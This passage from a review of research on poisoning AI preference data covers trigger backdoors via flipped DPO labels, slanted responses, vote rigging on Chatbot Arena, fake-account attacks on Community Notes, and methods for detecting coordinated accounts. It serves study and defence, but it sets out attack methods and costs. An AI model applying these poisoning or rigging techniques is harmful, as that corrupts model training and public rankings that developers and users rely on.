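Pathmanathan and colleagues used 42,537 of Anthropic's preference pairs about harmlessness, so an attacker who corrupts 0.5% of them changes roughly 212 pairs. The attacker reverses the labels on these pairs and adds a trigger, a fixed piece of text, to their prompts. The trained model should then behave normally until somebody includes the trigger in a question. Researchers call this a backdoor. To choose the pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a DPO model on clean data and picked those on which it most strongly favoured the originally preferred answer, because the loss gives false labels on such pairs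 the most weight.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 when this method was used to poison 0.5% of the pairs, compared with 2.26 when the 0.5% was chosen at random. Random poisoning reached 3.43 only when 4% of the pairs were poisoned. Earlier work by Rando and Tramèr on reinforcement learning also required about 4%, and choosing the pairs with the largest reward gap did not help in that setting.

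Forum voters can't add a trigger to somebody else's post. In the experiments closer to their position, the attacker only reverses labels, and reversing a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. That 25% is more than 10,000 pairs and fifty times the headline share of 0.5%. Reversing half of the labels at random leaves no information in them, so a group that controlled a quarter of the pairs, and knew exactly which quarter to choose, would have done about as much harm as making every label random.

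Knowing which pairs to choose is difficult without the developer's own model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential pairs for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, the other two models they tested. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of the pairs in their top 0.5%. An attacker who practised on an open model might therefore pick many wrong pairs for a company's private one.

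The settings developers choose also affected the poisoning. It grew stronger with each pass through the data and when the researchers lowered β, the penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Attackers who write the responses

An attacker who supplies whole pairs can write exactly what the model should learn. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a language model wrote replies that resembled the preferred ones but also mentioned a chosen entity, such as a company, favourably or unfavourably. The researchers added pairs containing these replies to two datasets, one of which had 349,000 training pairs and recorded upvotes for its replies. A marketing firm could post similar text on a forum, but it would also have to win the votes.

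*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a still more powerful attacker, who runs the service that a developer uses for RLHF and so has access that no voter has. The service finds the preference pairs about a chosen topic and reverses their labels before training starts. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on preference data more systematically, and later researchers have reused its training procedure.

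In an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted that procedure for a small experiment. Most of the paper is about supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and the attacks in that setting succeeded on 82% to 100% of test prompts. For the appendix experiment, they used DPO and poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. In each poisoned pair, the prompt was about AI, the preferred response was negative about AI, and the rejected response gave similar information without the negativity.

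| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs in which the model favoured the negative response, before training | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after training | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new prompts about AI, before training | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after training | 30% | 7% |

Both models had learned almost all of the false preferences, but their responses seldom reflected them. Yixin Wu and colleagues think this may be because DPO trains a model to raise the probability of one response relative to another, without necessarily making the preferred response likely. Suppose a model gives the honest response a probability of 10% and the poisoned one 1%. If training lowers the honest response's probability to 0.5% and leaves the poisoned one's unchanged, the poisoned response is now twice as likely as the honest one, but the model still writes it only 1% of the time.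 The other 98.5% of the time, it writes something outside the pair.

The difference between two-option and open-ended questions may partly explain the results of *LLM Hypnosis*. False feedback can change which of two given answers a model favours without much effect on what it writes in response to an open-ended question. A system that uses a reward model to choose between finished answers is closer to the two-option test, so it could be more exposed to false feedback than a chatbot trained with DPO.

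The appendix reports one run per model, each with one pass through the data. More passes might have produced a larger effect, as they did for Pathmanathan and colleagues. Even so, these attackers wrote both responses in every poisoned pair and supplied a tenth of the data, but with Qwen they got the answer they wanted only 7% of the time.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Hillel and colleagues argue that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. Their main evidence is the experiment with financial news. After they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, although the attacker supplied only about 1% of the data. If they are right, a company can't protect itself simply by collecting more feedback.

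*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows as datasets and models get larger. The result concerns pretraining and fine-tuning data, so it applies to preference votes only by analogy.

This seems to conflict with the vote arithmetic, in which a group's share decides everything, but the two can be reconciled. A backdoor's trigger is like the rare signal in Hardt and colleagues' CVs, and clean examples hardly compete with it. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* gave 1% of all the feedback but probably close to 100% of the feedback on the headlines it was promoting, since few of the 10,000 clean examples can have concerned them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback on other subjects does little to cancel the false signal.

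A better test of the share would keep the 100 poisoned examples and add honest users who ask about the same headline and reject the false answer. Hillel and colleagues didn't include this condition. The theory suggests that honest feedback would start to outweigh the attacker's once there was more of it. Popular questions would then be fairly safe, but obscure ones would be easy targets however large the dataset was, because few honest users ask them.

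The share of poisoned examples also matters if a developer trains on only a sample of its data. Suppose a company collects 10 million clicks and trains on a random 10,000. Each click has a one in a thousand chance of being used, so an attacker would need about 100,000 clicks to get 100 into training. *LLM Hypnosis*, by contrast, added clean examples without removing any poisoned ones.

Most of the other experiments can't help settle the question because they reverse a growing percentage of a fixed-size dataset, so the number and the share of reversed entries rise together.

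### Filters that miss the false labels

Developers could try to find and remove poisoned pairs before training, but most methods for doing this come from image classification and look for anomalies. In an image classifier, poisoned pictures tend to form a separate cluster in the network's last layer, and a statistical technique called the spectral method can pick them out. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such cluster in language models, even when 5% of the pairs were poisoned and the backdoor worked.

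This isn't very surprising for an attack that only reverses labels. Both responses in a reversed pair are ordinary text already in the dataset, and only the preference label is false. People sometimes prefer the worse answer, so even a careful reader can't be sure that a particular label is false.

Junlin Wu and colleagues tested three defences against their language-model attack with 0.3% of labels reversed. The first was the spectral method, the second removed the pairs that a trained model fits worst, and the third, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically. None made a significant difference. ALIBI did better on the Amazon reviews. With 10% of labels reversed, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting an item and about 40% for demoting one.

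Filters that remove unusual examples can miss poisoned ones. Yixin Wu and colleagues tested two common filters on their fine-tuning data, which consisted of single examples instead of pairs. One filter removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the other removes examples that the trained model fits badly. The poisoned examples looked more normal than the clean ones on both measures, so the filters caught almost none of them at the thresholds the researchers used. The researchers note that searching for examples that look too normal might work better.

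Changing how the labels are collected may be more useful. Junlin Wu and colleagues note that 70 annotators labelled the roughly 330,000 pairs in the full version of the dataset they used, so four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. They recommend using more annotators, giving each a smaller part of the data, and taking a majority vote on every pair. This should work for paid staff whose identities the developer has checked, but a forum score is already a kind of majority vote, and one person with many accounts can win it.

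None of these researchers could test the filters that large companies use. A company knows which account sent each click and when, whereas a public dataset usually contains only the text and the label. A company's defences could therefore be much better than the ones in these experiments, though it might also have hardly any. The models were also small. Hillel, Shi, Pathmanathan and the two groups led by researchers named Wu trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest *WorldPM* model. These experiments don't show whether a larger model would resist false feedback better or learn from it faster.

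### Honest votes for slanted answers

A bias can also spread without any false votes. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examines cases where slanted answers are also better written. Honest labellers choose these answers for their quality, but the label doesn't record why, so the reward model may learn to reward the slant too.

To create this problem, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer to prompts that contained a certain common phrase. About half were meant to be good answers that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and the rest were meant to be poorer answers that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

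Training with RLHF or DPO on GPT-4.1's preference labels raised the share of answers containing the word "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. In 41.2% of the preference pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human labellers produced the same pattern, with 36.1% and 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it was not choosing answers for the word itself.

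Hahm and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with nine other biases, including sexism and promotion of Coca-Cola. This time they used a reward model to pick the best of up to 16 answers, without retraining the language model. All nine biases became more common. In another test with the word "AI", the bias didn't grow when the two kinds of answer were equally good, but a slight difference in quality raised it from 11.0% to 33.2%.

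Existing remedies reduced the slant but also limited how much the models improved. Two reward-modelling methods designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the word out of at least a third of the answers, but the resulting models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. The model trained with a third method used the word in every answer and won more than 90%. Removing the slant also held back the writing because the two appeared together in the data.

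A company can use the same combination on forums. Its staff could write thorough, helpful replies that also recommend its product, and readers could upvote them because they solved a problem. If the staff hide who they are, this is astroturfing, but a search for suspicious voters would find nothing because every vote is real and independent. A developer who built preference pairs from those threads would be training on honest labels that favoured the product.

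The jump from 19.4% to 100% is a poor guide to how strong that effect would be, because the researchers trained the model on its own answers after building the bias into it. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link between slant and quality arises in ordinary training. Their test on two clean models is closer to the forum case, since those models learned from another model's answers. The word's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. In a separate test, they mixed slanted pairs into an ordinary preference dataset and used the resulting reward model to choose between answers. The bias began to grow when slanted pairs made up 5% of the data, but not at 3%.

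## Simulated attacks on recommenders, Chatbot Arena and Community Notes

The training experiments start with false labels already in the dataset and don't address how a group would get them past a voting system. Other researchers simulate attacks on the voting systems themselves. They add false votes to a copy of a platform's real voting records, rerun the platform's published scoring method and check how the results change. This keeps false votes off the live site and lets the researchers try the same attack with ten votes or ten thousand. Because the honest votes are real, so are the margins an attacker has to overcome, unlike the invented margins in the vote arithmetic. However, the simulations leave out reactions to the attack, such as moderators suspending accounts or honest users casting opposing votes.

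Recommender systems, such as those that suggest films from the ratings of people with similar tastes, were an early target. Two classic studies of these attacks are Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) and Mobasher and colleagues' *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2007). The attacker invents users and gives each one a profile of ratings. According to Selvam and colleagues, who review this work, the aim may be to promote an item, demote it, or make the recommendations worse in general.

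Most of the ratings in a false profile are for items other than the one under attack. They make the profile resemble real users, because this kind of recommender gives weight to a rating only when the person who gave it resembles the user receiving the recommendation. A single five-star rating from an otherwise empty account would influence hardly anyone. The attack on Community Notes similarly relies on a fabricated rating history to give one vote influence.

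### How a vote between two chatbots moves a third

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website that ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two models, chooses the better answer, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site calls this a battle. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert the results into a score for each chatbot. Developers use the same model for reward models, which score individual answers.

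The scores depend on one another. Suppose four chatbots have met in only three pairings:

- Ash and Birch have beaten each other 50 times each, so they get the same score.
- Birch leads Cedar by 55 votes to 45, which puts it ln(55/45), or 0.201, above Cedar.
- Dogwood leads Cedar by 60 votes to 40, which puts it 0.405 above Cedar, and so above Ash as well.

Now a group adds 13 false votes for Birch over Cedar. Birch's lead becomes 68 to 45, or 0.413. Ash's record against Birch is still even, so Ash rises too and passes Dogwood, although none of the false votes involved either Ash or Dogwood. On the real site, most chatbots have been compared directly with many others, so a vote between two of them affects a third much less than in this example.

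### How many votes it takes to move a rank

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names so that people judge only the answers, so anyone who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models and found that simple software could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. They then simulated an attacker who votes for or against the target when it seems to have appeared, and otherwise leaves without voting. They counted the false votes and the interactions, meaning all the prompts the attacker had to submit.

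| Target | Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |

According to the paper's text, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in its own results, pushing GPT-4o down took 3,125. GPT-4o already had 77,509 votes, far more than its neighbours in the ranking, and a model with many honest votes is hard to move.

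The attacker needs many more interactions than votes because there are 129 models. Any given model appears in about one battle in 65, so the attacker has to go through dozens of battles for each useful vote. This helps with defence because a website can count interactions even when no vote follows.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who also votes in battles without the target model, which Huang's attacker wasted. The attacker tries to identify both models in every battle and casts whichever vote most helps the target. In a test on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models, 20,000 false votes raised targets by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in battles that included the target. When the researchers kept the target out of every battle, the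 new method still raised it by five or six places, which confirms that votes between other models can change its rank.

Min and colleagues say in their abstract that "hundreds" of votes can improve a ranking. Twenty thousand votes for ten places averages 2,000 a place, so hundreds are probably enough only where two scores are nearly tied. They also count what Huang and colleagues call an interaction as a vote, which makes the two papers look further apart than they are.

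Counting places overstates success in the middle of the list, where these targets began at around 92nd on average. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered the same model on Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them, so chance alone can produce a difference of several places. A company would presumably care much more about the top of the list, where Huang's results suggest that moving a model one place usually takes tens of thousands of interactions.

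### What defences did to the cost

Huang and colleagues estimated an attack's cost with a formula that shows where a defence can act:

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, $m$ is the number the site allows per account, and the three costs are for one account, one action and the software that recognises the target's answers. Without defences, a single account is enough and each action is nearly free, so the total is about $440, almost all of it for the software.

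If the site allowed only 100 interactions per account, an attacker who needed 35,000 would have to obtain 350 accounts. Huang and colleagues estimate that discounting repeated prompts would cost the attacker about $2.20 more for each new prompt, or $77,000 for the same attack. These estimates are for outsiders. A company promoting its own chatbot can recognise its answers far more easily, so some of the defences would barely slow it down.

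The $440 was not a realistic price for attacking the live site, because Arena already had bot protection, usage limits and a filter for answers that name their model, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Arena told the researchers that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is some evidence that there were none, but Arena would not have noticed a successful attempt.

Both groups tested ways to find dishonest voters. Huang's method calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast an account's votes, and flags the account if its record is less likely than 99% of simulated honest ones, so it also flags about 1% of honest users. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but missed those whose other votes looked normal. The researchers could catch some of these by publishing slightly altered scores, which attackers might copy and honest voters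 would not, but larger alterations also made the public ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts after long runs of identical votes removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. Against their stronger attacks, they tried discarding any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results, but the target model still rose six or seven places. This filter also makes the ranking exaggerate real differences between models. If one model truly beats another in 75% of battles, the filter discards every honest vote in the other 25%.

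Since these studies, Arena has announced changes that mostly address a different complaint, the finding by Singh and colleagues that large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Arena replied that it would state explicitly that any developer may test several versions before release, and would mark retired models more clearly.

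In a policy last updated in April 2026, Arena says that it typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with increases for new and leading ones. Both groups of researchers assumed roughly equal chances. LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* favoured models with high or uncertain scores. If Arena shows a model more often, an attacker can reach it in fewer interactions, but Arena also reweights votes to cancel the effect of uneven sampling, which should make each false vote count for less.

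### Whether Arena votes train models

A rigged ranking misleads its readers, but rigged votes affect what chatbots learn only if developers train on them. Developers do have access to many of the votes. In its earlier policy, LMArena said that it shared conversations from tests of unreleased models with the models' developers "to help them improve their models". In answers to users' questions, it described the data it shares as "just the conversation and votes". LMArena has also released public datasets of battles, which anyone can turn into preference pairs.

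Developers have uneven access to Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data, because their models appeared so often. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to it, while developers whose models run on somebody else's computers could request only 20% of the data from their battles, including the votes. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) reports in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* that the organisers defend this sharing by saying that it helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people.

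The companies have not made public how much they train on the votes. Singh and colleagues think the companies probably use the data, but infer this from the commercial value of a high rank. The Llama 4 episode gives this inference some support. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that the version Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", but they did not say what data Meta had used to customise it.

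Singh and colleagues also measured how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. Their scores on a general knowledge test were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement was specific to the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write. Most of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and has complained about its treatment there, though the experiment doesn't depend on that complaint.

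The three copies learned by imitating examples, so the experiment did not test the effect of false votes. A group promoting one chatbot votes for that chatbot's answers whatever the question. A reward model trained on those votes might learn to favour the length, tone or layout of the chatbot's answers. Min's 20,000 false votes would make up about 1.2% of the enlarged record, and targeted label flips did damage at lower shares in some of the training experiments. But the attackers in those experiments used a trained model to choose which pairs to flip, and nobody has yet trained a model on a rigged copy of Arena's votes.

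### Why one-sided support fails on Community Notes

Arena adds up votes without regard to who agrees with whom, so a large enough group can always win. X designed Community Notes, its crowdsourced fact-checking system, to resist support from a single large group. Contributors write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, which is a form of bridging. Meta uses the same core algorithm.

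The algorithm learns from the ratings by matrix factorisation, a technique that film recommenders made popular. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The term $\mu$ is the average level of all ratings, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater tends to be. The rater's position $f_u$ and the note's position $f_n$ are numbers on a single scale, which in practice mostly follows political orientation. When they have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note because of its viewpoint. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm has accounted for the other terms. A note needs an $i_n$ above 0.40 to appear.

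The algorithm chooses all these numbers together, to make the predictions fit the ratings while keeping the numbers small. For a single note, we can plot each rater's position on the horizontal axis and their rating, minus $\mu$ and $i_u$, on the vertical axis. The best straight line through the points has slope $f_n$, and its height at the centre is $i_n$. If one side loves the note and the other hates it, the line is steep but its height at the centre is low.

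A small calculation shows how this works. Raters are at positions 0.5 and −0.5, and $\mu$ and $i_u$ are both 0.17, the average on X. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalties for large values used here, which are 0.15 for $i_n$ and 0.03 for $f_n$.

| Ratings the note receives | Note's position, $f_n$ | Helpfulness, $i_n$ |
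|---|---|---|
| Both sides in equal numbers, all "helpful" | 0 | 0.57 |
| One side only, all "helpful" | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Equal numbers, one side "helpful" and the other "not helpful" | 0.89 | 0.14 |

Only the first note scores above 0.40. The second note's ratings could be explained by either its helpfulness or its position, and the algorithm attributes them more to position because the penalty on position is one-fifth as large. The note's score stays below 0.30 no matter how many more people at that position rate it helpful. Helpful ratings from people nearer the centre would raise the score more, because their viewpoint explains less of their approval.

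### Accounts that only seem to disagree

This protection relies on the raters' positions being genuine. The algorithm infers each position from an account's earlier ratings, so one person could run several accounts with contrasting histories and have them all support the same note. The note would then appear to have support from across the political divide.

Selvam and colleagues tested this on X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. They first added 100 simulated accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes. The accounts ended up at positions from −0.4 to 0.4, a range wide enough to imitate both sides. They then calculated how many extra ratings would lift each note less than two weeks old above 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

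| Notes with a score below | Positions the simulated accounts reached | Any position from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the "helpful" threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% in the paper's abstract is for attackers who can occupy any position from −1 to 1. Real users hold such positions, but the simulated accounts didn't reach the ends of that range, so 7.0% is the better estimate of what this attack could do. As in the vote arithmetic, the closest cases are the easiest to reverse, and notes that most raters had rejected were safe.

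In the abstract, "lower quality" means that the algorithm scored a note below the median. An accurate note can also score low if few people from one side have rated it. The study therefore measures how easily a group can change X's decision, but not how often the new decision would be worse.

The researchers also found that, in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating raises a note's score. This can happen when all the existing raters are close together on one side and like the note. If someone further out on the same side rejects it, the best-fit line through the points tilts, and its height at the centre goes up. A system that treats every negative vote as disapproval would wrongly count such a rating as lowering the score.

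### The estimate of $30.50 a note

Selvam and colleagues put the cost of getting one note published at

$$C = c_m + n_v\,n_a\,c_a + n_v\,c_v$$

where $c_m$ is the cost of software for predicting how the algorithm will place a note, $n_v$ is the number of false ratings, $n_a$ is the number of accounts needed for each rating, $c_a$ is the cost of an account and $c_v$ is the cost of the labour for one rating. The software costs almost nothing. X requires a verified phone number, which they price at $3 a month, and a rating takes about ten seconds, or 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings from ten accounts then cost $30 + $0.50 = $30.50.

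This is a low estimate for a first attack. It includes one month of phone service, but X requires accounts to be six months old before they can rate notes. Phone service would cost $180 if the attacker had to keep the numbers for all six months. The formula also leaves out the ratings needed to build false histories, which would add $50 at 100 ratings for each of ten accounts, for a total of about $230. The attacker could then use the same accounts on other notes, which would lower the cost per note. None of these costs would deter a political campaign or a company. However, the estimate covers only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards that would raise the cost.

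Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, and Selvam previously interned on the team. They know the system better than outsiders could, and they disclosed a weakness in their own product, but they also have an interest in the remedy looking effective.

### Comparing a note's score with sampled raters

The attack works because people can choose which notes to rate. X could instead assign notes to raters at random, but it would then lose most of its ratings. The team's compromise uses the ratings that X already requests from some contributors through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. The system now calculates a note's score twice, once from all the ratings and once from only the requested ones. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't show the note as helpful.

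False accounts that seek out a note raise only the first score. To raise the second as well, the attacker needs accounts that X happens to ask for a rating. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for every one sampled, so $n_a$ would rise from 1 to 100. Ten sampled ratings would take about 1,000 accounts, and the estimated cost would rise from $30.50 to just over $3,000. Even then, fewer than ten of the 1,000 accounts would be sampled nearly half the time.

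The 1% is an illustration, and Selvam and colleagues don't report testing the filter against their own attack. The principle seems sound, though, because the effort an attack requires grows in proportion to the whole population of raters instead of the few who rate a particular note. Forums could apply it to the votes that developers train on by asking randomly chosen members about a comment and comparing their answers with its public score. A developer who only downloads the scores can't do this afterwards.

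### Ten accounts or a fifth of all raters

In simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated raters had to make up about 20% of all raters before they could suppress every helpful note they targeted. On a platform with a million raters, that would be 200,000 accounts, whereas Selvam and colleagues needed fewer than ten. Most of the difference comes from the two research teams' assumptions.

| | Selvam and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
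|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | Real ones from X | Simulated, in realistic numbers and proportions |
| Attackers' aim | Get one chosen note shown | Suppress all helpful notes with one political leaning |
| Where attackers vote | All on the chosen note | On whichever notes they happen to be given |
| Attackers' positions | Chosen to look diverse | Assigned at random |
| Measure of a good note | The algorithm's score | A true value set by the researchers |

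Truong's simulations had 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.84 million ratings, or 92 ratings per note. If a fifth of the raters are dishonest, an average note receives about 18 dishonest ratings, which is not so far from Selvam's figure of fewer than ten. The group has to be large because its members share a target but don't concentrate their ratings on particular notes. If they did, they could probably suppress a single note with far fewer people.

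Truong and colleagues also found that the attack became easier when honest raters were less impartial. If raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, a dishonest share of 5% to 19% was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Notes with the opposite leaning were almost unaffected, so users on that side might notice nothing wrong. The share of targeted notes that appeared publicly fell from about 20% to 1%. X could watch for such a drop, but it would need a reliable way to tell which side a note favours, and in these simulations the algorithm often got that wrong.

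Dishonest raters did even more harm when they attacked all helpful notes regardless of leaning. About 12% of raters could then stop every helpful note from appearing, without communicating with each other. Unlike the coin-tossers in the vote arithmetic, these independent raters were all biased in the same direction, so their errors didn't cancel out.

A filter meant to remove dishonest raters excludes anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's final decisions less than two thirds of the time. It worked well when there were few dishonest raters, but when they made up around 12% of all raters, they began to determine the decisions themselves and so passed the filter.

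Truong and colleagues set each note's true helpfulness in advance, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do on X. Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm failed to publish roughly a third or more of the helpful notes. That figure depends on their assumptions about how people rate, such as a single scale of political bias, and the result with real raters could be better or worse. Selvam avoids those assumptions by using real ratings, but then has no independent standard for which notes are good.

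### When users and defenders respond

On X, a note that gains helpful status through an attack becomes more visible and attracts more ratings, and honest raters may vote it back down. Selvam and colleagues didn't simulate this. The attacker would have to keep adding ratings, though perhaps not for long, since X locks a note's status after two weeks.

Min and colleagues simulated later voting on Arena by adding up to 100,000 genuine votes that their attacker couldn't foresee. These lowered the target model by only about one place on average. But the votes came from the historical record, so the people who cast them weren't reacting to the rigged ranking. Arena's visitors also don't know which models they are judging, which should limit herding but also prevents them from deliberately correcting a false rank.

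Defenders would also respond, especially to repeated attacks. X looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and it can discard their ratings or recalculate the scores without them. It also checks what a note's score would be without the most active 0.1% of raters. An attacker who reuses accounts to save money makes the group easier to find. The $30.50 estimate doesn't account for these defenses, so it is a poor guide to the cost of manipulating hundreds of notes.

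Some simplifications make the attack look easier than it would be, but one may make it look harder. Selvam and colleagues chose the best false rating one step at a time, and a search over whole combinations might show that fewer ratings would be enough. Their figures are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the live system.

X publishes its code, and its ratings after 48 hours. This helps attackers plan, but it also allowed the researchers to find this weakness. Arena publishes votes but can keep the details of its voter screening private. That makes attacks harder to plan, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many of Min's 20,000 false votes would have counted.

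## Detecting coordinated votes

A false upvote looks exactly like an honest one, so investigators study groups of accounts and check whether their actions are too similar to be independent. In the bus-stop poll, the resident with forty accounts might be exposed only because the accounts keep doing the same things.

### Linking accounts that act together

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the usual method.

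1. Choose a kind of behaviour that independent people would rarely share, such as upvoting the same obscure comments within minutes of one another, and collect a record of it.
2. Connect each account to the items it acted on.
3. Use those connections to link accounts to one another, with a stronger link for a greater overlap and less credit for items that everyone likes.
4. Discard the weak links and see which groups of accounts remain connected.

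They tried this on five sets of Twitter data. In one, about a Syrian volunteer organisation called the White Helmets, they linked accounts that had retweeted similar sets of tweets and kept the strongest 0.5% of links. Two groups stood out, one supporting the organisation and one attacking it.

Much of the evidence of coordination is repetition. Many people share the same link once, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time unless they are coordinating, according to reasoning quoted in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021).

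Outsiders can seldom apply the method to votes, because most sites publish totals without naming the voters. Facebook could apply it to Likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defined lockstep behaviour as at least $n$ accounts liking the same $m$ Pages, with all the Likes for any one Page falling within a fixed period. The paper's example used 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, though Facebook kept its real limits secret. A program can't check every combination of accounts and Pages, so CopyCatch starts from many random points and improves each candidate group step by step.

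The rule also restrains groups that it doesn't catch. An attacker who has reached the illustrative limits can add only about three Likes a day to each Page. That would ruin a business that sells Likes by the thousand, but it would matter much less on a forum, where five votes could reverse the outcome of the thread about the burnt pan.

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a later Facebook system that covered more kinds of action. SynchroTrap counted two actions as a match if they happened within a set time, such as an hour, and had the same target or came from the same internet address, depending on the application. The similarity of two accounts was the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If two accounts each followed ten people on Instagram and eight of those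 follows matched, there were 12 distinct actions and the similarity was 8/12, or 0.67. The system then grouped similar accounts.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the flagged accounts as malicious. Cao and colleagues suggest that so many attackers acted in step because they rent machines for limited periods and their customers set deadlines.

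To protect innocent users, Facebook acted only on large clusters, with a threshold of 200 accounts. The 21 accounts that overturned a 60–40 vote would have been far below that threshold. A group that comes together for a single vote is even harder to find because it leaves no repeated pattern.

### Comparing shared votes with chance

Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments in a week, and two people each vote on 20 of them at random. On average they will have 0.4 comments in common, and the chance of sharing eight or more is less than one in a billion. If they each vote on 500 comments, they will share about 250 even if they vote independently. A forum with 10,000 members has about 50 million pairs of members, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance for each pair will happen about 50 times.

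Pacheco and colleagues suggested that future work should compare each link between accounts with what chance would produce, and two groups of researchers did so in 2026. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) shuffled the record of who shared what, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly the same. They then measured how often a pair of accounts was at least as similar in the shuffled data as in the real data. That frequency is the pair's p-value, and a small one means that chance would rarely produce so much similarity.

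In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74 in the hashtags they used, so any fixed similarity cut-off would have treated both pairs alike. But the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair had one above 0.9, meaning its overlap was lower than chance would usually produce.

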